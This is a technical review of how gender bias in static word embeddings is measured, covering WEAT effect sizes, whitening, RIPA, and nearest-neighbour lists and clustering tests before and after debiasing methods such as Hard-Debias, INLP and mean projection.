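Suppose a simple debiasing method removes only 90% of each target word's component along the gender direction g, using v' = v − 0.9(v·g)g, and the difference between the average male and female attribute vectors lies along g. Each association then falls to a tenth of its former size, apart from the effect of small changes in vector length, but the effect size d hardly changes. The tiny p-values that Gonen and Goldberg found after Hard-Debias are therefore compatible with a large reduction in the association.

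Reporting the difference between the averages alongside d would reveal the change. One could also divide the new difference by the old standard deviation, which gives 0.012/0.063, or about 0.19.

Whether the unchanged d is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. If the claim is that the information has gone, a d of 1.90 is a good reason to doubt it, because a linear classifier can multiply a small component by ten and could still separate the two pairs of occupations perfectly. The unchanged d can mislead if the embeddings are used in a search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity, because an association of 0.01 affects the results much less than one of 0.10.

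### Uncertainty in short word lists

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use random numbers to illustrate their objection to averaging cosines before testing them. They drew distances for 16 target words from a single distribution, so there was no real difference, and deliberately chose an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27. When they tested the individual distances instead of the averages, the difference between the two groups of target words had a p-value of 0.02 for one attribute set and 0.22 for the other. Both are higher than the p-value from WEAT's method, but they aren't directly comparable with it, because WEAT tests the difference between the two attribute sets in one step.

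They also report that about 38% of such random samples have an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. That figure cannot be right for the set-up they describe, which amounts to drawing 16 independent associations from the same distribution. By a standard t-test, the probability of an effect size that extreme is below 1%, so pure noise is a poor explanation for the large effect sizes in the original tests.

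Their analysis of real word lists is more informative. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity. The model treats every cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) as a separate data point. Each gendered, racial or religious word has four average distances:

- to attributes from its own stereotype
- to attributes from another group's stereotype
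- to neutral descriptions of people
- to unrelated words, such as "hamburger" and "recursion"

The model draws each word's average from shared distributions, so it can estimate the overall pattern and the differences between words together. The prior for average distances is centred on 1, the value for unrelated words, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The results are intervals that contain 89% of the posterior probability.

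For test 7 in an embedding trained on Reddit, there was no reason to think that the distances differed systematically. In a list of gendered words and stereotyped occupations, the occupations were at an average distance of about 0.6 from the gendered words, compared with about 0.9 for the control words, which were neutral words and descriptions. But it made little difference whether the occupation matched the gender. A score that measured only the closeness between gendered words and occupations would have wrongly indicated a stereotype.

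They then looked at published debiased versions of the Reddit embedding. For gender, the already small gap between matching and opposite stereotypes narrowed, mostly because both moved together. Only "hers" changed noticeably. For religion, the share of stereotype similarities within the range the original researchers had treated as acceptable rose from 35% to 63%, but the pattern for "muslim" did not change. For race, the share of similarities within that range fell from 67% to 55% for neutral descriptions of people, which had needed no correction.

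The wide intervals are a good reason to use longer lists, but they don't show that there is no bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judge differences partly by whether intervals overlap, which they admit is crude. Their model may also be too cautious. Some occupations are closer than others to both male and female words, and the model treats this variation as noise, which widens the intervals. WEAT cancels the variation out, because each attribute word counts positively for X and negatively for Y.

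### Uneven embeddings and whitening

Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread evenly over all directions. Researchers call an uneven spread anisotropy. In the 2019 language model GPT-2, Ono and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.997 between randomly chosen vectors, so almost any two vectors look similar. The averages were much lower for static embeddings, at 0.19 for GloVe and 0.06 for word2vec. A constant added to every cosine would cancel in WEAT, but anisotropy also lets a few directions with high variance dominate the cosines, which can affect some words more than others.

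To correct for it, Ono and colleagues use a form of whitening. They estimate the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ from up to 100,000 words or sentences, and transform each vector v into

z = Σ^(−1/2)(v − μ)

This centres the embedding at zero and rescales it so that its variance is the same in every direction. Of the transformations that do this, they chose the one that moves the vectors least.

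They ran the ten original tests on seven models before and after whitening. In 22 of the 70 cases, the result crossed the 0.05 significance threshold; 12 associations lost significance and 10 gained it. Some changes were large. In GPT-2, the effect size for associating musical instruments rather than weapons with pleasant words went from −0.87 to 1.05. Other results were already near the threshold before whitening, such as one whose p-value fell from 0.0517 to 0.002.

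In the two static embeddings, 4 of 20 results changed, and all four were associations that disappeared. Two of them were gender tests in word2vec:

| Gender test | GloVe, d before | GloVe, d after | word2vec, d before | word2vec, d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Science and arts | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.59 |

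Anisotropy alone doesn't explain which results change. Word2vec had the most even spread of the seven models, yet three of its results changed, compared with one each for GloVe and the very uneven RoBERTa.

Ono and colleagues argue that whitening restores the conditions under which cosines measure meaning. The evidence is good for GPT-2, where the correlation between the model's similarities and human ratings of word pairs rose from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. Psychologists would also expect an association between instruments and pleasant words. For word2vec, the correlation fell slightly on one benchmark (0.69 to 0.66) and rose slightly on the other (0.44 to 0.47). That gives little reason to think the whitened effect size of 0.09 for maths and arts is more accurate than the original 0.97. Benchmarks of general similarity would be weak evidence about gender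 in any case. A better check would be whether whitening improves the correlation with employment statistics that Caliskan and colleagues found.

For debiased embeddings, there is also a mathematical reason to think that whitening defines a different association. Suppose that a method multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix M, which can shrink directions but not delete them. The covariance matrix becomes MΣMᵀ. For two vectors u and v, measured from the mean, the dot product after whitening is then

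(Mu)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(Mv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

M has dropped out, so re-estimating the whitening after debiasing gives the same cosines as whitening the original vectors. A method that shrinks the gender direction by 90% in all words would leave the whitened scores unchanged. (In practice, Ono and colleagues add a small constant to the variances for numerical stability, so the cancellation is not exact.) Whitened scores thus measure associations that someone could recover by rescaling the vectors, while ordinary scores measure those already visible in the cosines.

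Ono and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both scores, but they did not test how much the results depend on the text used to estimate the whitening.

### Proposed replacements

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose to replace WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA). It finds a gender direction b from gendered pairs in the same way as Hard-Debias, and computes

RIPA(w) = w·b

For a single pair (x, y), b is (x − y)/‖x − y‖. Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, the RIPA of a word w in word2vec is a constant times log[p(w | x)/p(w | y)], where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. A word that is equally likely to occur near x and near y scores zero, even if x is much more common than y. RIPA doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so if the gender component of w shrinks to a tenth of its size, its RIPA does too.

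The link to probabilities lets researchers compare an embedding with its training text. In a word2vec embedding of Wikipedia, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 200 randomly chosen neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text (0.119 in the embedding against 0.125 in the text). But 68 words from stereotyped analogies were more gendered in the embedding, at 0.450 against 0.253. For "nurse", the association with women grew from 0.190 in the text to 1.047 in the embedding.

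However, RIPA can't provide independent evidence that projecting out b worked, because the projection makes every word's RIPA exactly zero. RIPA is the same calculation as bias by projection, except that the word vectors keep their original lengths. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to depend little on the choice of gendered pair, provided that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. But in the comparison of ten pairs on 320 occupations, *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* found an agreement of 0.42 for RIPA, slightly below the 0.45 for differences of cosines.

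RIPA has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend leaving one out, arguing that an embedding doesn't record how often two words occurred together, so it can't be used to work out how likely an association is to be accidental. Schröder and colleagues object to RIPA's use of vector length because many programs compare words by cosine alone, and because longer vectors would count for more in an average over several words.

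Valentini and colleagues favour a score computed directly from text, without an embedding. The score, log[P(w | F)/P(w | M)], compares how often a word w occurs near female words F and near male words M. In their shuffled text, it did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. It misses indirect associations, such as those that pass through synonyms. It also cannot test a debiased embedding, because projection changes the vectors but not the text.

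Cancellation is easier to fix. Averaging the absolute value of cos(w, â − b̂) over all the target words gives a score that is zero only if every word is neutral and has a maximum of 1 whatever the attribute words. In a 2021 paper, Schröder and colleagues propose a score called SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings), prove that it meets both of their requirements, and add separate measures of skew and stereotype. Both approaches still depend on cosines to a chosen list of words, so they have the same problems with frequency and word choice.

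Bias scores may also disagree with one another. Du and colleagues compared differences of cosines, RIPA and a score based on each word's nearest neighbours. The scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.92, but by a stricter measure of agreement, their consistency was low for most words and most gendered pairs.

### Detecting an association and certifying its absence

In WEAT's defence, Caliskan and colleagues designed it to show that an embedding contains a particular association, and never offered it as proof that an embedding is free of bias. Schröder and colleagues likewise consider the test suitable for confirming that a stereotype exists, provided that researchers report the p-value with the effect size, but not for proving that none exists or measuring the amount of bias.

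The objections about cancellation and scale apply only when someone uses a low WEAT score as evidence of no bias, or compares two scores to show how much bias a method removed. WEAT tests whether X and Y differ. If the words in each set have associations of 0.2 and −0.2, the sets don't differ, and a score of zero is correct. A consistent difference between the sets is also still a difference after every association has shrunk to a tenth of its original size.

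The defence does not cover the effect of word frequency, because a test built to detect associations should not find them in shuffled text. Schröder and colleagues' 2021 paper therefore goes too far in calling a high effect size "a certain indicator of bias". Anisotropy, too, can create associations as well as hide them. Word choice is less of a problem for detection if researchers fix the lists in advance, but a significant result still applies only to the words on those lists.

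Gonen and Goldberg used WEAT for its intended purpose, detecting associations, when they showed that associations with first names survive Hard-Debias and GN-GloVe, although differences in the frequency of those names could have contributed to the result. Ravfogel and colleagues instead took high p-values as a sign that INLP had removed the association, a claim that needed evidence from outside the test.

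## What nearest-neighbour lists before and after debiasing show

Researchers often print the three nearest neighbours of some sample words before and after debiasing, and compare them by eye to show that the words have kept their meanings. If "couch" is still next to "sofa", its vector probably represents roughly the same meaning as before. Four papers published between 2020 and 2023 contain such lists, each for a different debiasing method. All four used GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words.

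### The published lists

Ravfogel and colleagues listed the neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words before and after 35 rounds of INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues later used the same 40 words for mean projection, so the two methods can be compared directly. These are six of the 40 rows:

| Word | Before | After INLP | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| relying | rely, relied, relies | rely, relied, relies | rely, relied, relies |
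| couch | sofa, sitting, bed | sofa, couches, loveseat | sofa, sitting, bed |
| vulnerable | susceptible, fragile, affected | susceptible, vunerable, fragile | susceptible, fragile, affected |
| perpetual | eternal, continual, irrevocable | irrevocable, datejust, perpetuity | eternal, continual, irrevocable |
| ta | si, tu, ti | que, bien, ele | si, tu, na |
| himself | him, herself, his | herself, oneself, he | herself, him, myself |

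Ravfogel and colleagues saw "minimal change" in the INLP list and concluded that the method does no significant damage to the meanings of words. Most of the new neighbours make sense. Even "datejust" has an explanation, since the Oyster Perpetual Datejust is a watch. But the change is not small, since Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted 43 new neighbours out of 120 after INLP and only 8 after mean projection. Only ten of the 40 words kept all three neighbours after INLP.

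In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the directions in which word vectors vary most closely with the gender label and projects them out. Removing two directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.2%. They compared the nearest neighbours of ten random words, "secretary" and eleven first names before and after removal, and saw "little to no difference".

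Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) introduced iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) in *Shielded Representations*. It trains a small neural network to predict gender, moves each vector towards the nearest point where the network rates both genders equally likely, and repeats this with a new network. A nonlinear classifier could still predict gender with 69.9% accuracy after IGBP, compared with 94.4% after INLP. Their nearest-neighbour list has ten random words and no names, and they too reported "minimal change".

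| Method | Random words | New neighbours | First names | New neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 40 | 43 of 120 | 22 | 56 of 66 |
| Mean projection | 40 | 8 of 120 | 22 | 24 of 66 |
| SAL | 11, including "secretary" | 2 of 33 | 11 | 7 of 33 |
| IGBP | 10 | 2 of 30 | none | none |

The figures for INLP and mean projection are as published. The printed lists actually contain 23 names, and a recount gives 44 and 9 new neighbours for the random words and 58 and 25 for the names, which does not change the comparison.

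The percentages for random words can't be compared across all four methods, because SAL and IGBP used different words. Names can be compared fairly across three methods, because all eleven names in the SAL list also appear in the INLP and mean projection lists. Of these names' 33 neighbours, INLP replaced 28, mean projection 8 and SAL 7.

### Why random words mostly keep their neighbours

A single projection changes the similarity of two words very little unless both have a large gender component. Let two vectors of length one have cosine c and components g₁ and g₂ along the gender direction. Projection subtracts g₁g₂ from their dot product and shortens the vectors to √(1 − g₁²) and √(1 − g₂²). The new cosine is therefore

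(c − g₁g₂) / √((1 − g₁²)(1 − g₂²))

If c is 0.70 and the components are 0.05 and 0.04, the new cosine is 0.698 / 0.998, which is still 0.70 to two decimal places. If both components are 0.4, the cosine falls to 0.54 / 0.84, or 0.64.

Most words in a random sample are like the first pair. Only "becky", "chloe" and "himself" are obviously gendered among the 40 words, and in the recount these three account for 4 of the 9 new neighbours after mean projection. A list of random words therefore mainly tests whether a method leaves alone the words it had little reason to change. This is a useful check, but a method that projects out one direction will nearly always pass it.

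Ravfogel and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that INLP preserves the structure of the embedding. Their Lemma A.2 concerns the distance between two vectors x and x′ before projection, d, and after projection along a direction w of length one, d_P:

(d − d_P)² ≤ (x·w − x′·w)²

Debiasing can't change the distance between two words by more than the difference between their gender components. If the components are 0.05 and 0.04, the distance can change by at most 0.01.

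The lemma is correct, but it guarantees less about neighbours than it seems to, because it limits the straight-line distance between vectors, while the lists rank words by cosine. If two words have a cosine of 0.70 and each has a gender component of 0.4, the lemma implies that projection leaves the distance between them unchanged. But their cosine falls to 0.64, because projection shortens both vectors.

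The lemma also covers only one projection, and INLP used 35. Because the 35 directions are perpendicular, the limit for all of them together is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If two words differ by 0.05 along each direction, the limit rises from 0.05 to √(35 × 0.0025), or about 0.30. Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.70 are only 0.77 apart, so a limit of 0.30 permits a great deal of change. (The actual change in this example would be about 0.06.)

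INLP also removes 35 of the embedding's 300 dimensions. A word vector spread evenly over all 300 would lose about 12% of its squared length, regardless of its gender component. This helps explain why INLP replaced so many neighbours of words like "couch" and "seaside".

The directions IGBP removes vary from word to word. How far it moves a vector depends on how confidently the network assigns it a gender, and a vector that the network can't classify stays where it is. This may be why so few neighbours changed, although ten words are too few to be sure.

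### What happens to first names

First names have large gender components, and their neighbours change much more:

| Name | Before | After mean projection | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| sophia | anna, lydia, julia | hagia, antipolis, sofia | hagia, antipolis, topkapi |
| joseph | francis, charles, thomas | mary, francis, charles | joesph, dreamcoat, abboud |
| james | john, william, thomas | john, william, thomas | jassie, nightfire, perse |
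| ariel | sharon, alexis, hanna | israel, israeli, gaza | peterpan, mermaid, cinderella |
| charlotte | raleigh, nc, atlanta | raleigh, nc, atlanta | raleigh, greensboro, nc |

After INLP, "sophia" is no longer close to other women's names. Its new neighbours relate to the Hagia Sophia in Istanbul, the nearby Topkapi Palace, and Sophia Antipolis, a technology park in France. The original vector already contained these associations, because a static embedding combines every use of a word, but similarity in gender had kept "anna" and "lydia" closer to "sophia" than the words now closest to it.

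The cosine formula shows how debiasing can reverse the order of two neighbours. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "sophia" and "anna" both have gender components of 0.4 and "hagia" has none. If the cosine of "sophia" with "anna" is 0.60, debiasing lowers it to 0.44 / 0.84, or 0.52. If the cosine of "sophia" with "hagia" is 0.50, debiasing raises it to 0.50 / 0.92, or 0.55. So "hagia" can overtake "anna" even though the vector for "hagia" does not change.

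Ravfogel and colleagues lean towards seeing this change as intended removal rather than lost meaning. They point out that first names tend to move towards family names, such as "robert" towards "pattinson", and that family names are gender-neutral. A program that screens CVs arguably should not infer an applicant's gender from the name, but one that works out whom "she" refers to needs the information that Sophia is usually a woman's name. Bolukbasi and colleagues would have kept such information, because they wanted to change only gender-neutral words.

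INLP also removed information other than gender. If it had removed only gender, names should have stayed close to other names, but of both genders. This partly happened after mean projection, where "mary" became the nearest neighbour of "joseph". Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that 14 of the 24 new neighbours after mean projection were first names, 5 of them of the opposite gender. After INLP, only 10 of the 56 new neighbours were normally spelled first names. The vector for "James" lost much of the information that James is a first name, and moved away from "john" and "william" towards "nightfire", a James Bond video game, and "perse", a clothing label.

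"Sophia" is a less clear example of damage by INLP than it first appears, because mean projection, which removes only a single, well-chosen direction, gives it two of the same three neighbours. The neighbours of "Charlotte" were already related to the city in North Carolina before debiasing, so there was little for either method to change.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues say that a targeted method should change the neighbours of gendered names but not those of random words. This is a better standard than minimal change everywhere, which an untouched embedding would meet perfectly. However, it doesn't specify how much the names' neighbours should change. A large change may reflect either thorough debiasing or damage, and one has to read the new neighbours to tell which.

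### What a small sample can miss

A sample of random words can easily miss damage that affects few words. If a debiasing method ruins a share q of the vocabulary, the probability that a random sample of n words includes at least one ruined word is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Share of words ruined | Number in a vocabulary of 150,000 | Chance with 10 words | Chance with 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 750 | 5% | 18% |
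| 5% | 7,500 | 40% | 87% |

A sample of 40 words would usually include a damaged one if one word in 20 were damaged, but if only 750 words were damaged, it would miss all of them more than four times out of five. A researcher would need to sample about 600 words to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 750. Even these figures assume that the researcher recognises every damaged word.

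By the same calculation, if none of 40 random words is damaged, the true share of damaged words could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. For ten words, the limit is 26%. The lists from Shao and colleagues and from Iskander and colleagues are therefore much weaker evidence than the phrases "little to no difference" and "minimal change" suggest, although both groups also used other tests.

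A larger random sample is inefficient, because debiasing is most likely to damage words with large gender components, which are a small part of the vocabulary. Sampling separately from groups such as first names, family words, stereotyped occupations and neutral words would be better. Three of the four papers partly did this by adding names to the random words. If a researcher picks the words in each group by hand, though, the sampling calculation no longer applies, and the researcher can choose words that happen to look good.

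### How many neighbours, and which changes count

The share of neighbours that differs between two lists can depend a good deal on k, the number of neighbours listed. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, compared the neighbours of "momentum" in two embeddings that word2vec had learned from the same Wikipedia text. The top three words were the same in both, though in a different order. Two of the top ten words in the first embedding (20%) were missing from the top ten in the second, and four of the top fifteen (27%) were missing from the second's top fifteen.

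Rettenmeier also ranked 1,000 words by how well their nearest neighbours survived retraining, varying the number of neighbours considered. The correlation between the rankings based on two and 50 neighbours was only 0.42 for GloVe and 0.29 for FastText, and 0.65 for word2vec.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) seem to disagree in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, where they found that ten neighbours worked about as well as 100 for GloVe. But they looked at groups of words with similar frequency, while Rettenmeier ranked individual words. Both can be right, because k may hardly affect the overall pattern but matter a great deal for "couch". A list printed for inspection shows the neighbours of individual words, so Rettenmeier's result is more relevant to it.

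With k = 3, near-duplicates take up much of the list. The neighbours of "relying" are "rely", "relied" and "relies", and those of "measure" are "measures", "measuring" and "measured". Such words occur in almost the same contexts, so they will probably remain neighbours even if the vector has lost much of its subtler meaning. Ten words kept the same three neighbours after INLP, and in each case at least one neighbour was another form of the word. Of the 44 new neighbours in the recount, 13 were other forms or spellings of the sampled word, such as "couches", "ordered" and "vunerable".

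A simple count also treats all changes alike. When "couches" and "loveseat" replace "sitting" and "bed" as neighbours of "couch", the new list is arguably better, because a loveseat is a kind of couch and sitting is something people do on one. The count would be the same if the two new neighbours were random words. The count may also be zero even though the order of the neighbours or their cosines have changed.

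Researchers could reduce these problems by merging different forms of a word before they choose the neighbours, and by printing the cosines as well as the words. They could also show the lists to people who don't know which embedding produced each one. In all four papers, the researchers who judged the lists had developed one of the methods being compared.

### How much change is normal

None of the four papers sets a threshold for "little change" in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues used the phrase "minimal change" for a list in which 36% of the neighbours were new, and Iskander and colleagues used it for a list in which 7% were new. Haghighatkhah and colleagues treated Ravfogel and colleagues' list as evidence that INLP disturbs the embedding too much. They disagree partly because Ravfogel and colleagues mainly considered whether the neighbours after debiasing were sensible, while Haghighatkhah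 and colleagues mainly considered whether they differed from those before.

A natural baseline is how much the neighbour lists change when someone retrains the embedding on the same text. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs give different vectors, and neither is more correct than the other. If debiasing replaces no more neighbours than retraining does, it is hard to call the change damage.

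Wendlandt and colleagues measured a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. They trained word2vec three times on articles from the arts section of the *New York Times*. For the word "international", pairs of embeddings shared an average of only four of the ten neighbours. Its nearest neighbour was "metropolitan" in one run, "ballet" in another and "national" in the third. Even words that occurred 100 to 200 times often had unstable neighbours. GloVe was the most stable of the three algorithms they tested.

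Changes in the text have an even larger effect. For *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), Antoniak and Mimno drew random samples of documents from collections of court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts, repeating some documents and omitting others, and trained 50 embeddings for each setting. In seven runs of word2vec on opinions from one US appeals court, no word was among the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" every time. One run had "viability" and "abortion" near the top, while another had "incarceration" and "visit". Some pairs of lists for the same word had no neighbours in common.

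INLP applies a fixed matrix to one finished embedding, so every new neighbour results from the debiasing and not from noise. Retraining only provides a scale for judging how large the change is.

One also cannot directly compare the 36% for INLP with the 60% for "international", because Wendlandt and colleagues used ten neighbours instead of three, a less stable algorithm and only about 28,000 sentences of text. The GloVe vectors in the debiasing papers came from 42 billion tokens, and Antoniak and Mimno found that larger collections give more stable neighbours. Retraining GloVe on that much text would probably replace fewer neighbours, but nobody in the four debiasing papers measured how many. The missing experiment is to train several embeddings on the same text, debias each of them, and compare the changes from debiasing with the differences between the original embeddings. It is straightforward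 but would take a lot of computing.

Rettenmeier raises a deeper objection to counting neighbours, which is that whether a list changes depends on how closely spaced the cosines are. In the first "momentum" embedding, the third and fourth neighbours had cosines of 0.626 and 0.593, but the tenth and eleventh had 0.572 and 0.571. A tiny shift can swap the tenth and eleventh but is unlikely to change which words are in the top three. Rettenmeier predicted how many neighbours a word would keep from the average spacing of its cosines alone, assuming the same amount of random variation for every pair of words. For the single nearest neighbour, the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.97 or higher in almost every case. Rettenmeier concluded that neighbour overlap is practically independent of how far a word's vector has moved.

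That conclusion applies to comparisons between different words, such as a claim that debiasing changed "couch" more than "relying". It matters less when comparing two methods on the same words, because the original spacing is the same for both. The difference between 43 new neighbours for INLP and 8 for mean projection is therefore good evidence that INLP disturbed those words more, although the count of 43 is much less informative by itself.

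### Finding obvious damage

Neighbour lists are still useful. They are easy to produce, need no human ratings, and can be understood without any mathematics. They also reveal problems that an average would hide. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues could not have learned from a single score that "sophia" had moved towards Istanbul.

Nearest-neighbour lists work best when debiasing has severely damaged an embedding. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) compares the neighbours of "nurse" in the original word2vec embedding and after four debiasing methods. After two versions of Hard-Debias, the neighbours still made sense, though they included stereotyped words such as "housekeeper". After RAN-Debias, they seemed to have little to do with nursing. After the paper's own method, the top 20 included "clinic", "hospital" and "patient". One word is not enough to rank the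 methods, particularly when the paper proposes one of them, but a list of neighbours unrelated to nursing is a good reason to investigate.

Less obvious damage may require a different test. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) describes a program that sorts words into topics such as politics, science, sports and entertainment. After hard debiasing, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 85.5%, and it often mistook science words for words about politics or entertainment. A list of three neighbours might not have revealed this, because science words can keep their nearest neighbours if they move towards politics as a group.

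The lists of names also give reason to doubt the other claim, that the bias has gone. After SAL, a linear classifier can do little better than chance at telling whether a word leans male or female, but the three nearest neighbours of "ruth" are still women's names: "helen", "esther" and "margaret".

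## Bias that remains among the neighbours of a word

As long as the nearest neighbours of "ruth" are women's names, anyone can guess from them that Ruth is a woman. Gonen and Goldberg made the same point about ordinary words. After debiasing, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which people also associate with women.

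Words that leaned towards the same gender remain grouped together after projection, because projection barely changes most similarities between words. An unchanged list of neighbours may therefore show that a word has kept its bias as well as its meaning.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for gender and one that separates care work from sport. Female-leaning words lie near (−0.3, −0.5) and male-leaning words near (0.3, 0.5). Deleting the first coordinate makes every word neutral as measured by projection onto the gender direction, but the second coordinate still separates the two groups perfectly.

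Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described this kind of indirect bias, using "receptionist" and "softball" as their example. Gonen and Goldberg object that they treated it as a nuance and offered no method for dealing with it.

### Clusters, classifiers and neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg took the 50,000 most frequent words of each embedding and dropped very long words, words with capital letters, digits or punctuation, and words that the debiasing method treats as gendered by definition. This left 26,189 words for Hard-Debias and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. A word's original bias is its bias by projection before debiasing. GN-GloVe has no version from before debiasing, so they measured original bias in a plain GloVe embedding trained on the same text.

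"Lipstick on a Pig" first uses k-means to sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters. K-means groups vectors that lie close together and receives no gender labels. The paper then trains a classifier that can draw curved boundaries on 1,000 of 5,000 strongly biased words and tests it on the other 4,000.

Finally, they introduced bias by neighbours, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that originally leaned towards one gender. They measured how closely this share correlated with the word's original bias, for the vocabulary in general and for a list of professions.

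| Test | word2vec before | After Hard-Debias | Plain GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Bias by neighbours, vocabulary (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Bias by neighbours, professions (correlation) | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows, so both methods leave most of the information in place. GN-GloVe does better on clustering, and Hard-Debias does better on the other three tests.

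The clustering result is weaker evidence of remaining bias than it looks, because k-means might separate sport from clothes and motherhood even in an embedding without any stereotypes. For Hard-Debias, the most female-leaning words include "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning include "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman". The professions are a fairer test because they are all words of the same kind.

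The correlations are also a poor measure of how much bias remains. Suppose that male-leaning words make up 20% of one profession's neighbours and 80% of another's, and that debiasing moves every profession's share nine tenths of the way to 50%. The two shares become 47% and 53%, but the correlation with the original bias does not change. A high correlation shows that the professions have kept their original order, which refutes a claim that debiasing removed all the bias but does not show how much it removed.

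Gonen and Goldberg consider this hidden bias more dangerous than stereotyped analogies with "he" and "she", which they call "party tricks". A program that screens CVs could learn to favour men by relying on words associated with men, even if none of those words is explicitly gendered.

They expected similar results for adversarial debiasing, but did not test it. This method trains the embedding against a second program that predicts each word's gender component, and penalises the embedding when the prediction is correct. Kenna (2021) ran the test in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, on a word2vec embedding of Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. Adversarial debiasing reduced clustering accuracy from 99.4% to 66%, compared with 88.9% for a simple projection, and reduced the neighbour correlation from 0.884 to 0.431, compared with 0.693 for the projection.

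These reductions are much larger, but the embedding had only 1,312 words, so the 100 neighbours used for each word were almost 8% of the vocabulary. Kenna also did not check whether the words had kept their meanings, which matters because replacing every vector with random numbers would have produced even better scores.

### What the debiasing theorem guarantees

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection does remove bias, in a precise but narrow sense. Let M be a table that records how strongly each word w is associated with each context word x in the training text. For a set S of word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", they call w unbiased if

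M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S

Now let B be the space spanned by all the difference vectors x − y, and remove from w everything that lies in B:

w_d = w − proj_B(w)

According to their debiasing theorem, the table one can reconstruct from the debiased vectors is unbiased with respect to S. The proof is short. Under the first two assumptions behind their Proposition 1, M(w, x) equals λ w·x for some constant λ, so

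M(w, x) − M(w, y) = λ w·(x − y)

The debiased vector w_d is perpendicular to every difference x − y, so the right-hand side becomes zero. Under these assumptions, projection has the same effect as training on a text in which "nurse" is associated equally with "man" and "woman".

Hard-Debias doesn't quite meet the conditions. It first scales the vectors to length one, which can make it impossible to reconstruct the table, and it removes only the main direction of the ten differences instead of the whole space they span.

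Even a method that meets them guarantees neutrality only for the word pairs in S. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more closely associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", or the reverse, because the two pairs need not have the same vector difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender.

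It is probably only part of the explanation, because the theorem doesn't require any change in the associations between neutral words. For two neutral words w and v, the same calculation gives

M_d(w, v) = λ [w·v − proj_B(w)·proj_B(v)]

If both words have small components in B, the second term is tiny and the association between them hardly changes. Adding more gendered pairs to S would enlarge B, but "nurse" and "receptionist" could still appear in similar contexts even in a text where every occupation appears equally often near male and female words. The theorem and the clusters are therefore compatible. Ethayarajh and colleagues define bias by a word's associations with gendered words, while Gonen and Goldberg also count its associations with other stereotyped words.

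### What INLP removes and what it leaves

INLP learns its directions from thousands of words instead of a few gendered pairs, so it should remove more of the hidden bias. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiments of Gonen and Goldberg on it, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues later did so for mean projection:

| Test | Before | After INLP | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, accuracy | 100% | 49.3% | 50.6% |
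| Overlap between clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% | 0.53% |
| Small neural network, accuracy | not given | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Bias by neighbours, professions (correlation) | 0.852 | 0.734 | 0.745 |

The overlap in the second row is a V-measure, which is 0% when the clusters are unrelated to gender and 100% when they match it perfectly, so it isn't on the same scale as Gonen and Goldberg's accuracy. For two clusters of equal size, an overlap of 0.31% corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%, and Hard-Debias's accuracy of 92.5% corresponds to an overlap of about 62%. By this test, INLP is a large improvement.

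The other two tests give very different results. A chessboard helps to explain how all four results can be true together. If female-leaning words lie on the white squares and male-leaning words on the black ones, the average position of both groups is the centre of the board. No straight line separates the colours much better than chance, and cutting the board in half produces two equally mixed clusters. But most words have neighbours on their own colour, and a neural network can learn boundaries that follow the squares. Something similar may happen in an embedding with many small groups of related words, each leaning towards one gender.

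The bias-by-neighbours test and the neural network test are closely related. A classifier that labels each word by the majority gender of its neighbours will work well whenever neighbours tend to share a gender. This classifier isn't linear, so linear guarding doesn't protect against it.

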